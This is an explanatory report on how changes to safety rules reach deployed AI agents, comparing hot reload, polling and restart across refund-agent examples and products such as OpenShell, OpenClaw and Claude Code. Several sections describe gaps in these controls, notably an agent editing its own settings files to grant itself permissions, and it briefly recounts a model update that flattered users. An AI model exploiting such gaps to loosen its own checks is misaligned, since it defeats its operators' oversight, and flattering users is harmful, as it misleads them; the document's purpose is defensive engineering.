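# Hot reload or restart: how changes to safety rules take effect in deployed AI systems

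## How a deployed AI system reads its safety rules

A deployed AI system consists of a model, usually a large language model, and the software that sends it messages and acts on its replies. When that software lets the model take actions, such as changing a file, sending an email or refunding a customer, people call the combination an agent. Operators limit what an agent may do, and they write most of these limits outside the model, in database tables, settings files and pages of instructions. A system's policy is everything outside the model's weights that determines what the system may do. A policy version is a complete, numbered snapshot of the policy that cannot be changed. Some products call it a "generation" or a "revision".

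A process (a running program with its own memory) usually works from a snapshot, its own copy of one policy version, rather than rereading the original each time it needs a rule. Operators can rewrite a policy in seconds, but a running process can keep applying its old copy long afterward. There are two ways to update the process. A hot reload replaces the policy in the running process without stopping it. A restart stops the process, session or sandbox and starts it again, so that it rereads the policy.

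### Where the rules sit

Some of what an agent will and won't do comes from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A developer can't edit a single prohibition in the weights as they would edit a row in a table. To change this behaviour, they have to train the model further and deploy the result, so the policy doesn't cover the weights.

Filters are separate models that read the main model's inputs or outputs and flag or block some of them. Developers have usually trained these filters on labelled examples, so a filter's rules are also stored in weights, though those of a smaller model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a different design, in which the developer gives the filter a written policy along with each text, and the filter reasons from the policy to decide how to classify the text. The developer can then change the rules by editing the policy, without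 retraining the filter.

The system prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation. It may contain a rule such as "ask a manager before refunding more than $500", and a capable model will usually follow it. But nothing outside the model enforces the rule, and a cleverly worded message from a customer may cause the model to break it.

Rule tables hold limits in a form that ordinary code can evaluate. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in Cedar, an open-source language for authorization rules. According to the example's description, only a user named John may process refunds, and only for "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts under $500. The software evaluates the code, so a refund of exactly $500 does not qualify. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and any request that a rule prohibits, even if other rules permit it.

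A tool is a named operation, such as "read file" or "process refund", that the software offers to the model. Tool permissions determine which tools the agent may request and which of those need a person's consent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, these permissions are lists of allow, ask and deny rules. The program checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, according to *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a University of Vermont guide for its staff and students.

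The operating-system sandbox confines a running process to certain files and network addresses. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code evaluates a permission rule before a command runs, largely from the command's text, while the operating system enforces the sandbox as the command runs, so the limits hold even if a permitted command does more than its name suggests. Claude Code's sandbox also differs from permission rules in coverage, since it confines only shell commands and the processes they start. It does not confine the built-in tool for reading files, and the Vermont guide calls believing otherwise the most common mistake.

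An operator changing one rule may have to change it at several of these layers. If the figure in the table drops to $100 but the system prompt still mentions $500, the model will keep proposing refunds on the old terms. The prompt is then a stale copy, meaning a stored rule, decision, credential or text that still reflects an earlier version.

### From the model's proposal to the effect

Suppose a customer writes that a product arrived broken and asks for a refund. The application sends the model the message and a list of available tools. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model returns a structured request with a tool's name and a set of arguments. It never runs anything itself, so at this stage the refund is only text. In a test case in AWS's *Policy Integration*, the arguments of a refund call are order 12346, amount 750 and reason "Defective product".

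The text then reaches the enforcement point, the component that checks a proposed action or output against the policy and allows, blocks or escalates it. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a software framework for running agents, writes the check as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

T stands for the tools, A for the possible arguments, Σ for the current state of the system and P for the active policy. PROMPT means the software asks a person. The policy is one of four inputs, so an identical call can get a different answer if either the policy or the state has changed. The state plays a large role in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), where the checks are small pieces of code that examine a call's arguments and the current contents of the database. In its tests, such checks could raise the share of tasks the agent completed, because they blocked calls that would have silently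 corrupted the data and made the task unrecoverable.

The policy P is rarely a single document. Agentao combines fixed safety checks, restrictions for the particular run, rules from the user or the host application, presets and each tool's defaults. An operator who wants to know whether the policy has changed may need to check each source.

If the answer is ALLOW, the application runs the tool by calling the payment service, which moves the money. The application then sends the outcome back to the model, which may request another tool or reply to the customer. If the call is denied, many systems refer it to a person, while *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, returns the denial to the agent so that it can try something else. An in-flight action is one that the model has proposed, or that a check or a person has approved, but that has not yet had its full effect. The refund is in flight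 from the time the model proposes it until the money has moved.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, states that the boundary at which a system enforces its rules determines which operations are visible to the enforcer and which effects it can block. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* places enforcement in a gateway, a separate service between the agent and its tools that intercepts each request, evaluates it and logs the decision. Because the check runs outside the agent's own code, a manipulated agent is less likely to bypass it, but the check covers only traffic that passes through the gateway. A check on tool calls may miss what a tool does once it is running, so some systems also confine the tool's process or intercept its web requests.

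Some tools run on the model provider's machines. Anthropic, for example, runs web search and a few others itself, so a search has normally taken place by the time the operator's application receives the response. The operator can choose not to offer such a tool, but a check in the application's code comes too late to stop an individual search.

### Four moments at which a process can read its policy

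An enforcement point can check every call and still use a very old version of the policy. Sapien, for example, checks every call against a policy that a language model writes once, before the agent starts the task. Whether a rule change has taken effect depends on when the process last read the policy, which it can do at any of four moments.

A deployed AI system can read its safety policy from storage at every decision. A new rule then applies to the very next decision, but every call requires a lookup, and the system depends on a store that may be slow or down. When the enforcement point cannot read or validate the current policy, it must either block actions (fail closed) or let them through (fail open).

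A deployed AI system can read its safety rules when it detects a change, either by watching a file for edits or by polling, which means checking for changes at fixed intervals. Nobody has to deliver the change, but polling can delay it by up to one interval, and different machines detect it at different times. OpenClaw, software that connects agents to chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack, uses both methods. According to OpenClaw's *Config hot reload*, it watches its configuration file and also runs a comparison every five minutes in case it missed an edit, so a missed edit can wait up to five minutes. Claude Code watches its local settings files in a similar way. The wait is longer for settings that an organization distributes from Anthropic's servers, because Claude Code fetches them when it starts and then polls once an hour, according to Anthropic's documentation.

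A deployed system can read its rules on an explicit signal, a command that the operator issues after editing them. The operator can choose when to load the rules and learns at once whether the load succeeded, but if someone forgets to issue the command, or it fails to reach a machine, the old rules stay in effect there. Cisco's *Hot reload* documents such a command for DefenseClaw, a product that checks agents' actions against rules. If the new rules contain an error, the command fails, and a process that already has a working policy in memory keeps using it.

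A system can also read its rules once, when it starts. The same rules then apply until the process ends, which makes its behaviour easy to reason about, but a change takes effect only after somebody restarts the process, interrupting its work. Claude Code's output style setting worked this way in June 2026. It was part of the system prompt, which Anthropic said the program rebuilt only after a restart or when the user cleared the conversation.

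Some products load different rules at different times. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, keeps its file rules and network rules in a single policy file. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that the file rules are fixed when OpenShell creates the sandbox, while an operator can replace most of the network rules as the agent works. If an operator edits both, the network changes can take effect in the running sandbox, but the file changes require recreating it. Designers choose when each rule should load based on what could go wrong if it takes effect late or in the middle of a task.

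A setting in OpenClaw can also be read more than once between the file and the decision. The main process detects an edit to the file and updates its snapshot. For some settings it does nothing more, and the parts of the program that use the setting get the new value when they next read the snapshot. The process and a component inside it can therefore read the same policy at different times.

### The refund example

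In an invented example, a shop runs an agent that answers customers and issues refunds. Refunds up to a limit go through without human approval. The enforcement point escalates larger ones to a member of staff, who has to approve them, whereas the AWS rule quoted earlier denies anything over its limit. The limit is stored as a number in a row of a database table. Forty identical worker processes check and pay refunds, and each keeps a snapshot of the table.

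| Part of the system | Figure |
|---|---|
| Worker processes | 40 |
| Interval at which each worker polls the table | 30 seconds |
| Time a worker takes to load a new version | 2 seconds |
| Time for which a worker caches (stores and reuses) a decision | 60 seconds |
| Time between the check and the payment | 20 seconds |
| Longest customer session | 2 hours |
| Limit in version 41 | $500 |
| Limit in version 42, stored at 14:00:00 | $100 |

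Staff change the table through a control path, the approved route for changing policy. The control path authenticates the person making the change, requires a colleague to review it, validates it, gives it a version number, distributes it and logs it. At 14:00:00 version 42 replaces version 41, and the limit falls from $500 to $100. This is a tightening change, which blocks some actions that were permitted and permits nothing new. The agent can no longer make refunds above $100 and up to $500 on its own. Going back to $500 would be a loosening change, which permits something that was blocked and blocks nothing new.

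The database now holds the correct limit. Suppose a worker checked a $300 refund at 13:59:50, under version 41, and the payment service is due to pay it at 14:00:10. Does the old limit apply because the check is over, or the new one because the money has not moved?

The forty workers poll at different times and hold cached decisions as well as snapshots, so when does the last one start applying version 42? If a customer opens a session with the agent at 13:45 and asks for a refund at 15:45, in the same session, which limit applies?

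Suppose a colleague with a database password finds $100 too strict and, at 14:20, types 1000 into the row. This is an out-of-band edit, a change written straight to the database or file that holds the policy, without going through the control path. Nobody has reviewed the new number, and there is no version 43. The stored policy now differs from the approved one, and the workers may be enforcing either, so operators need a way to find out which. Engineers call any difference between the approved, stored and enforced policies drift.

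## Deciding which rules may change while the system runs

Designers have to decide how a change to each setting will reach a process that is already running. A setting is live if the process rereads it at every decision or detects edits automatically, on-signal if the process rereads it when given a reload command, and restart-only if the process reads it only at startup. Designers should choose each setting's class in advance so that nobody first discovers during an emergency that a rule needs a restart.

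### Five questions about a setting

The first question is whether a running process can adopt the change at all. Code that looks up a refund limit before each refund will find the new number at the next lookup. But a program gives some limits to the operating system at startup and can't take them back, and other settings depend on components that it installs only at startup. Both kinds are restart-only, whatever the answers to the other questions. If operators urgently need to tighten one, they can block the same action at another layer, for example by denying the file-reading tool until they can rebuild the sandbox with narrower file rules.

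Whether a change tightens or loosens a rule also matters. If a tightening change arrives late, the agent keeps doing something the operator has just forbidden, whereas a late loosening change means the agent keeps asking for approvals it no longer needs, which is annoying but usually harmless. Tightening changes should therefore load live where possible, while loosening changes can wait for a signal. A single setting can have both classes. For example, a refund limit might load live when it falls and on signal when it rises.

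Some edits tighten a policy in one place and loosen it in another. Suppose an operator replaces one payment service's address with another's in a network allowlist. If the old policy permits the set of actions A and the new one permits B, the operator can first load A ∩ B, which permits only the actions in both sets, and then load B. The first step only removes permissions, so it can take effect while the system runs. The second only adds them. Between the two steps, the agent can't reach either payment service and refunds stop, so the operator has to decide whether a short outage is acceptable. A system prompt's rules are prose, so nobody can calculate A and B for it, and it is safer to treat every edit to a prompt as a possible loosening.

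Designers also need to know who can write the setting. A programming agent can often edit the files in its project, which may include its own settings. If the process loads them live, the agent can grant itself a permission and use it a moment later. Claude Code limits this risk by ignoring certain values from certain files. According to Anthropic, a project's own settings files cannot switch on the mode that bypasses permission checks, though a user's or an organization's settings can. Before version 2.1.257, any settings file could switch it on. Claude Code also lets anyone tighten a few other settings but not loosen them. For example, according to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, a "false" in any settings file turns off a tool called Artifact, and no file can turn it back on.

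Some settings are safe only if they change together. Suppose the shop's refund limit consists of a number and a unit, and staff replace "100, dollars" with "10000, cents". The limit is the same, but a worker that has loaded the new number but still has the old unit will permit refunds of up to $10,000. Both values belong in one policy version, and each worker should switch to that version in a single step. If the software can't do that, the pair should be restart-only.

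Finally, the decision depends on what a restart would interrupt. If the process has no work under way, a restart causes little disruption. In the shop, a worker needs 20 seconds to finish paying refunds it has already checked. Restarting customers' sessions is more disruptive because a session can last two hours, so staff must either cut customers off or wait.

### OpenShell's fixed and replaceable rules

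NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox divides its settings mainly by whether they can change while the sandbox is running. The *Policy Schema Reference* labels each section of the policy static or dynamic. The static sections cover files, the process's user identity and the behaviour of Landlock, a Linux kernel feature. The dynamic sections cover network access and optional extra checks on network traffic, such as one that removes API tokens from outgoing requests. An operator loads new dynamic rules with a command, so this report classes them as "on signal".

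Landlock lets a program restrict its own access to files. The program gives the kernel a list of permitted paths, and the kernel then checks the program's attempts to open files against that list. Any process the program starts inherits the restriction. Landlock has no operation for removing a restriction. If it had one, an attacker who took over the process could use it.

Replacing the list doesn't work either. A process can add a second list, but the kernel then permits only what both lists permit. If the first allows the folder "orders" and the second allows "returns", the process can open neither. Landlock could in principle tighten the rules this way, but a process has to apply the new restriction to itself. An outside supervisor can't impose it on a running agent, and relying on the agent to restrict itself would be unwise. In OpenShell, narrower file rules also require a new sandbox.

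Network rules are easier to replace because the agent's process doesn't hold them. According to NVIDIA, almost every outbound connection passes through a supervisor, which uses a policy engine to check whether the program may reach its destination. The supervisor can load new rules while the agent keeps running.

The one exception is for programs that need an ordinary TCP connection, such as database clients. TCP is the basic protocol for carrying data between two machines, and a database client may not support web proxies, so OpenShell intercepts the connection. When the client looks up the database's name, OpenShell checks that the policy lists the name and returns an artificial address. When the client connects to that address, OpenShell identifies the intended name and port and checks the calling program against the current policy. It then connects to one of the real addresses it recorded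 during the lookup.

OpenShell installs this machinery only when it creates a sandbox whose policy already contains a TCP endpoint (a permitted destination of this kind). If an operator later adds a first TCP endpoint to a sandbox without the machinery, OpenShell rejects the whole update and keeps the old policy. But if the sandbox started with a TCP endpoint, the operator can remove it and add it back through ordinary reloads. An operator who may need a database connection later can therefore create the sandbox with a TCP endpoint and remove the endpoint immediately. The machinery stays in place, and the agent has no access until the operator restores the endpoint.

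### OpenClaw's class for every setting

OpenClaw has many more settings than OpenShell. According to OpenClaw, its main process, the Gateway, automatically assigns each changed setting to one of three classes. For a "restart" change, the Gateway restarts. It applies a "hot" change while running, although this may involve restarting one part of it, such as the connection to a chat service. For a "none" change, it only updates its snapshot of the settings, which components read later.

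The Gateway chooses the class by finding the most specific rule that matches the setting's name. Most settings under "gateway", such as the network port, need a restart, but a more specific rule allows live changes to "gateway.roles", which defines what different users may do. If no rule matches, the Gateway restarts. This default is sensible because a developer who forgets to classify a new setting will cause an unnecessary restart, which people will notice. If the default were "none", some component might keep using the old value without anyone noticing.

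Most changes to OpenClaw's safety settings no longer need a restart. Operators can change tool permissions, approval rules for commands and user roles while the Gateway runs. If an operator narrows a role, the Gateway disconnects the affected users and stops their work. Widening a role leaves existing connections open, but they don't gain the new permissions.

Several rules cover settings that have to change together. By default, changing the general limit on attachment size restarts the components that handle chat services, so that they all adopt the new limit at once. An operator can replace the Gateway's password live, but changing the authentication method requires a restart.

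OpenClaw has retired its "hot" mode and its "restart" mode, in which every change restarted the Gateway, and its repair command converts both to "hybrid", the default. In hybrid mode, the Gateway applies changes without restarting when it can and restarts itself when it must. The only other mode is "off", in which the Gateway still checks the file for errors but most changes wait for a manual restart. Operators who distrust hot reloads can use "off", but then urgent changes that tighten the rules also wait.

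In hybrid mode, a "restart" label means only that the software must restart to load the change. The Gateway restarts by itself, so the change can take effect without a person's approval. An agent that could write to the configuration file could therefore change restart-class settings too, though the restart would cause a brief interruption.

### Claude Code's move from startup capture to live reload

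Claude Code has changed whether edits to hooks can take effect while it is running. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point, such as just before it uses a tool. Organizations use hooks to enforce rules that are too complicated for a list of permissions. A hook can block a tool call, but according to the October 2025 documentation, it could also approve one and so bypass the permission system. Hooks run with the user's access to files, so a malicious hook can do damage without involving the model.

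According to that documentation from Anthropic, Claude Code took a snapshot of the hooks at startup and used it throughout the session. If someone edited the hooks in a settings file, Claude Code displayed a warning, and the edit took effect in that session only after the user reviewed it in a menu. Anthropic's stated purpose was to keep malicious changes to hooks out of the current session. The precaution also delayed good changes, such as a new hook to block a dangerous command, until the user reviewed them.

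By June 2026, Claude Code was reloading both permissions and hooks in running sessions, according to Anthropic. A new blocking rule now takes effect soon after someone saves it, so users don't have to abandon a long session to get it. Anthropic says the menu where users once reviewed changes is now read-only. An edit to a settings file, whether good or malicious, normally takes effect without review.

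Other safeguards cover part of the gap. Claude Code runs a hook called ConfigChange when it detects a change to a settings file. Anthropic says this hook can stop the change from taking effect, but somebody has to write and install it first. Organizations can also install hooks that project and user settings cannot remove or disable, so an agent that edits a project's settings can add hooks but can't turn off the organization's.

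One remaining review step may also slow down a useful change. According to Anthropic, when an organization distributes a new hook from Anthropic's servers, a developer in an interactive session has to accept it before it takes effect. This prevents someone else's commands from running on developers' machines without their approval, but an administrator who uses a hook to close a security hole has to wait for each developer to accept it. A setting that needs no approval would take effect at the next hourly poll.

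### How fast each layer can change

The class of a setting determines only how quickly a process picks up a finished change. Preparing the change can take much longer, depending on the layer.

Rule tables are the quickest to prepare. In *OpenAgentFlow*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put a single enforcement point in front of several kinds of agents and added rules to it after deployment, without changing any agent, prompt or model. The enforcement point applied all six core rules they inserted. Of 30 test cases involving changed rules, 27 gave the expected result, and the other three failed because of how the rules matched actions, not because rules failed to arrive. The test is small, but it suggests that the hard part of changing a rule table quickly is writing a rule that covers the right actions.

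A system prompt is just as quick to edit, but the effect of an edit is harder to predict. The model may follow a new sentence in some conversations and not in others, so the operator has to test it.

Filters that read a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, are almost as quick to change, whereas a conventional filter needs new examples, training and testing before it can apply a new rule. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it acknowledged that the model needs more time and computing power for each item, and that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

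Operators can reduce both problems by letting simple rules decide the easy cases. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,220 recorded agent actions, using the language model Qwen3.8-27B as the judge. When the model judged every action, it wrongly intervened in 11.41% of the safe ones. When their system applied its rules and cheaper checks first, only 502 actions reached the model for a final decision, and that rate fell to 1.96%. The researchers were testing their own system. The arrangement also helps with urgent changes, because operators can add a rule at the first stage without waiting to see how the model interprets a new policy.

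Model weights are the slowest layer to change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an incident that allows a direct comparison with the system prompt. On Friday, April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving unacceptably, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

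OpenAI already had the old weights but still needed about a day to restore them. Training corrected weights would have taken longer. The prompt change came sooner but was only a stopgap. The longest delay, though, was the two days OpenAI took to decide that something was wrong.

For an urgent change, operators can first use the fastest layer that can block the action, then correct the slower ones. If the refund agent starts approving fraudulent claims, staff can lower the limit in the table, then rewrite the prompt or retrain a filter to recognize the fraud.

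### Arguments for restarting and for reloading

Some engineers prefer to restart the system for every change to a safety rule, because a restarted process uses one known policy version. After several hot reloads, a process's behaviour may depend on which components loaded which changes.

This argument assumes that startup goes as planned. According to NVIDIA, if a machine's kernel doesn't support Landlock, OpenShell by default logs a warning and runs the agent without Landlock's file restrictions. An operator who recreates a sandbox on an older machine may therefore give the agent more access than it had before. A stricter option aborts the startup instead. A restarted process may also load an outdated policy from a cache. When operators restart forty workers in turn, old and new rules operate side by side until the last worker has restarted.

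A restart also has the serious advantage of reaching components that a hot reload might miss. Some of OpenClaw's chat connections, for example, copy certain rules when they start. The Gateway has to refresh these connections after a rule changes, unless they declare that they read the rule live. This default is cautious, but a wrong declaration would leave an old rule in use. Designers can reduce the risk by having every component read from one shared snapshot, but they can't easily prove that no component has kept a private copy. Restarting the whole process removes any copy in its memory.

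The third argument for restarting is that an agent can't benefit immediately from a permission it has granted itself. The delay gives people time to notice the edit, but the next restart will load it, whoever triggers the restart and for whatever reason. The delay therefore protects the system only if the agent can't cause a restart and somebody checks the file beforehand. Denying the agent write access to the file is a stronger defence, and it works for live settings too.

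The main argument for reloading is speed in an emergency. All forty of the shop's workers can have the lower refund limit within 32 seconds, including polling and loading time. A restart-only rule can take much longer. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code session left open for weeks can lag behind a new policy. For example, a minimum version requirement prevents an outdated copy of the program from starting but doesn't end a session already running.

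Mistakes take effect just as fast. If a user mistypes the path to a hook's script, Claude Code can pick up the error in a running session. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default usually lets an action proceed when the hook that should check it can't start, so the typo may disable the check. The user can set the hook to block the action instead. In an emergency, staff can also stop the agent rather than reload or restart it. This blocks new actions without anyone having to write a correct rule, but customers have to wait.

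Reloading also preserves work. If the shop changes an unrelated network rule, a customer two hours into a session doesn't have to start again. This benefit is smaller when the change affects the work in progress, because a system that enforces the new rule properly may have to stop that work anyway, as OpenClaw does when an operator narrows a role. A restart can also preserve some work. In the 2025 version of Claude Code, resuming an earlier conversation started a new session behind the scenes, as Anthropic noted. The program captured hooks at startup, so a user could load new hooks by resuming the conversation.

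### Six settings of the refund agent

Suppose the shop's agent runs in a sandbox like OpenShell's, behind a proxy that checks network addresses. The table below applies the five questions to six of its settings, and two of the results need explaining.

The system prompt mentions the refund limit, so the two should change together. But if staff lower the limit, they can apply it before the new prompt is ready. Staff may have some extra refunds to approve while the old prompt is in use, but no refund above the new limit will go through without approval. Raising the limit isn't urgent, so staff can load the new number and the new prompt with one signal.

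The workers could probably adopt a new address for the policy database while running, but all the other rules in the table come from that database. If someone entered the address of a test database by mistake, the workers could all load the wrong policy within one polling interval. If the address can change only on restart, staff can restart one worker, check which policy it has loaded and then restart the other thirty-nine.

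| Setting | Can a running process adopt it? | Who can write it? | What must change with it? | What would a restart interrupt? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | Yes, when a worker next polls | Staff, with a colleague's review | The limit stated in the system prompt | Refunds between check and payment | Live when lowered, on signal when raised |
| Switch for the refund tool | Yes, at the next tool call | Staff on duty can turn it off; turning it on needs review | Nothing | Refunds between check and payment | Live when turned off, on signal when turned on |
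| System prompt | Yes, at the next request to the model | Staff, with a colleague's review | The refund limit | Customer sessions of up to 2 hours | On signal |
| Network allowlist | Yes, because the proxy holds it | Platform engineers | Credentials for any new service | Customer sessions of up to 2 hours | Live when removing an address, on signal when adding one |
| Sandbox file rules | No, because the kernel can't lift or replace them | Platform engineers | Nothing | Customer sessions of up to 2 hours | Restart-only |
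| Address of the policy database | Probably, but a mistake would replace every rule in it | Platform engineers | Credentials for the database | Refunds between check and payment | Restart-only, one worker first |

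## Loading a new set of rules safely

At 14:00:00, version 42 of the shop's refund policy goes into the database. Each of the forty worker processes then has to replace version 41 in its own memory while refund requests keep arriving. The safest method is to build the new policy separately, check it, and switch to it in a single step.

### The steps of a load

The pseudocode below shows one worker's load, followed by the way it makes a decision.

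```
on a detected change or a reload command:
    wait until the source has been quiet for 300 ms
    with the load lock held:                 # one load at a time
        candidate = read every part of the policy
        if candidate.version <= active.version: stop
        errors = validate(candidate)         # all parts together
        if errors: report them, apply the failure response, stop
        new = read-only snapshot built from candidate
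        old = active
        active = new                         # one atomic assignment
        report new.version
        retire old

to decide on a call:
    p = active                               # read the reference once
    return p.check(call)
```

The wait matters mostly for policies stored in files. A text editor may save a file in several writes, and a worker that reads too early gets only part of it. If the file is JSON, the missing bracket at the end causes an error. In YAML, also common for policies, a list of deny rules that breaks off after the third rule can still be valid, so the worker would load a policy without the remaining rules. Kvlar, a policy engine that watches its files, waits 300 milliseconds to treat a burst of saves as one change. A checksum of the whole policy is more reliable than a fixed wait, which is only a guess about how long the writing takes. The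 shop's workers read from a database, so they can skip the wait if staff store all of version 42 in one transaction.

The worker then rereads every part of the policy, including the unedited parts, and validates them together, because some errors appear only when parts are combined. In NVIDIA's example, two OpenShell network entries cover the same host with equal specificity but have conflicting settings for inspecting its traffic. Each entry is valid alone, but OpenShell rejects the pair before activating any of the new policy.

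Validation can miss errors in a rule's logic. According to Cisco, DefenseClaw parses every module when it compiles its rules but doesn't run the policy's tests, so a rule with "greater than" in place of "less than" would compile without an error. DefenseClaw has separate commands to validate and test the rules, and Cisco recommends running both before a reload.

The new snapshot has to be read-only. If some component could edit it later, the number 42 would no longer identify one set of rules, and a rule could change in the middle of a decision.

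The worker finds its snapshot through a reference, the snapshot's address in memory. Replacing the reference is atomic, so a decision gets either the old address or the new one. DefenseClaw achieves the same thing with a lock. Its reload command sends a request to a helper process, which loads the rules into a new store, compiles them, and then swaps that store for the old one while holding a lock that blocks evaluations. According to Cisco, a reload that fails never reaches the swap.

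An atomic swap isn't enough if the system reads the reference to the current rules twice during one decision. It might look up the tool in version 41, and by the time it looks up the approval rule, the reference might point to version 42. The system should therefore read the reference once per decision and use that snapshot throughout.

After the swap, the worker reports which version it has loaded. Without this report, operators know only which version is in the database. OpenShell's update command can wait for the sandbox and return one code if the policy loaded, another if it failed validation and a third if time ran out. A timeout does not show that the update failed, because the policy may load a second later. DefenseClaw returns "reloaded", but Cisco documents no way to query the active version. An operator can submit a test action to its dry-run service and infer the version from the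 decision. A "reloaded" response does not always mean that an enforcement point is using the new rules, because if no shared engine is attached, the command only checks that they compile in a throwaway engine.

Finally, the worker retires the old snapshot. It lets decisions that began with version 41 finish with it, then frees the memory. It also has to discard decisions it cached under the old rules, as DefenseClaw does with the cached verdicts of its language-model judge. The shop's workers cache decisions for 60 seconds, so without this step, a worker could keep reusing version 41's approvals for up to a minute after the swap.

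### A half-loaded policy

Suppose version 42 also splits the refund tool in two. Version 41 has one tool, "refund", and one approval rule, which requires a member of staff to approve any refund above $500. Version 42 has "small refund", for amounts up to $100, and "large refund", for anything more. It requires approval for all large refunds but no small ones. In both versions, a call goes ahead if no approval rule applies to it.

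A worker might update its tool list and its approval rules separately. A customer then asks for $2,000.

| Tool list | Approval rules | Result for a $2,000 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Version 41 | Version 41 | Staff must approve it |
| Version 42 | Version 42 | Staff must approve it |
| Version 42 | Version 41 | No rule covers "large refund", so the worker pays it |
| Version 41 | Version 42 | No rule covers "refund", so the worker pays it |

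Neither the old rules nor the new ones permit an unapproved refund of $2,000, but both mixtures of the two do, so loading the parts in a particular order doesn't help. The worker would permit such a refund from the first update until the second or, if the second update fails, until somebody notices.

If the system blocked every call that no rule covers, as Cedar does, this mistake would lead to a refused refund. But that wouldn't catch a mix of old and new parts in which a rule applies but contains the wrong value, like the earlier example of an amount in cents with its unit still in dollars. Preventing both errors requires loading the parts as one version.

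DefenseClaw, as Cisco describes it, keeps its policy in three places: modules in Rego, a language for writing policies; packs of scanner rules in YAML; and a data file with severity tables, trust lists and the action to take in each case. Every Rego evaluation uses the data file, so a new module combined with an old severity table could produce a decision that nobody intended. Under the reload instructions, operators edit the modules or the data file and then issue the reload command. The instructions don't mention the scanner rules, so an operator who has changed all three should check each one separately.

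Merging changes can also create permissions that nobody requested. An OpenShell network rule lists programs and destinations, and every listed program may reach every listed destination. A rule with three programs and four destinations permits 12 combinations. If an operator adds one program and one destination, meaning only to let the new program reach the new destination, the rule permits 20 combinations (4 × 5), seven more than intended. NVIDIA says OpenShell rejects the whole update unless the operator has declared the full scope of the merged rule. To allow only the new combination, the operator can put it in a separate rule.

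### When the new rules are invalid

Suppose staff are lowering the refund limit because of a wave of fraud, and someone types "1OO", with two letter Os, in version 42 of the policy. The workers can't accept that version, so they need another policy to use.

DefenseClaw, Kvlar and OpenClaw keep the last valid policy when a new one is rejected. This is a good choice for routine edits, because a typing error interrupts nobody. Here, though, staff are trying to get rid of the old policy. If three fraudulent claims for $400 arrive every minute and staff take 20 minutes to notice the rejection, the workers pay out $24,000. The system also looks healthy because every worker is running a valid policy, and staff who think they have fixed the problem may stop watching it.

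By default, OpenShell enters quarantine if the supervisor that controls a sandbox's network access receives an invalid policy. The supervisor then denies new outbound connections and closes those that belong to the previous policy. The next valid policy ends the quarantine automatically. Operators who care more about availability can configure OpenShell to keep the last valid policy instead, but it still blocks connections from a sandbox that has never had one.

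Quarantine does not cover every rejected policy. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's central gateway usually checks a policy before storing it, and if the check fails, the active policy stays in force whichever mode the operator has chosen. The person making the change gets an error message immediately, which is enough for a routine edit. In the fraud case, that person has to correct the rule or stop the agent, because it will otherwise keep running under the old policy.

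Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), which records a design decision about a policy engine for agents, argues for blocking actions when the engine fails while evaluating a rule. If errors let actions through, an attacker who can cause errors, for example with malformed input, can bypass all the controls. This is a strong reason not to let actions through after an error, but it doesn't show whether to block actions or keep the last valid policy when a new one fails to load, since the old policy would still restrict the agent. Blocking also lets the attacker shut the agent down.

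Blocking everything can cause an outage even without an attacker. All forty workers would read the mistyped limit within 30 seconds and stop paying refunds, including $10 refunds that both versions permit. Organizations can make a similar trade-off in Claude Code by requiring it to fetch fresh settings before it starts. It then exits if the fetch fails. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* warns that nobody can start the program while the settings server is unreachable. The login command still works, because expired credentials may have caused the failure. Any system that blocks needs a similar exception, or operators may be unable to deliver a fix.

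Claude Code usually takes a third approach to an organization's settings. It removes individual invalid entries, then drops any whole setting that is still invalid, and applies the rest. One bad entry therefore can't delay an urgent rule elsewhere in the file. If nothing in the settings from the server is usable, Claude Code keeps the last ones it accepted.

The risk depends on the missing entry, since the agent can do less without an allow rule and more without a deny rule. Suppose an organization replaces a working deny rule with a broader one and mistypes it. Salvage removes the new rule after the old one has already gone, so the error handling itself produces a half-loaded policy. The agent may then be able to do something that both versions of the rule were meant to block.

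Anthropic reduces the risk by giving some settings a stricter fallback. If the list of permitted MCP servers (outside programs that supply tools) is wholly invalid, Claude Code permits no servers. If the list of forbidden servers is invalid, however, Claude Code drops it with a warning because, according to Anthropic, forbidding every server would block some that the policy never named. Claude Code also drops an invalid minimum version, so that a bad update can't stop the program from starting. If a settings file isn't valid JSON, none of its settings apply, so a missing comma can remove more protection than a misspelt rule.

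The shop could respond differently depending on whether the failed change was meant to tighten or loosen the rules. Staff would mark each version as tightening or loosening in a header that workers can read even if the rules are broken. If a tightening change failed, workers would switch off the refund tool, keep version 41 for everything else and alert staff. Customers would still be unable to get refunds for a while, but the rest of the agent would keep working. If a loosening change failed, workers would keep version 41.

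### Overlapping loads and components that fall behind

A worker starts loading version 42 at 14:00:00, and a slow database makes the load take ten seconds. At 14:00:05 staff store version 43 and send a reload command, and the second load takes two seconds. The worker switches to version 43 at 14:00:07 and then to version 42 at 14:00:10, when the first load finishes. It keeps the older rules until something triggers another load.

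The lock in the pseudocode prevents this by allowing only one load at a time. The version comparison prevents a delayed copy of version 42 from replacing version 43. OpenClaw also finishes applying one configuration before it starts the next. If a newer edit overwrites a change that hasn't yet taken effect, OpenClaw doesn't report the earlier change as successful, so the person who made it can find out that it was never applied.

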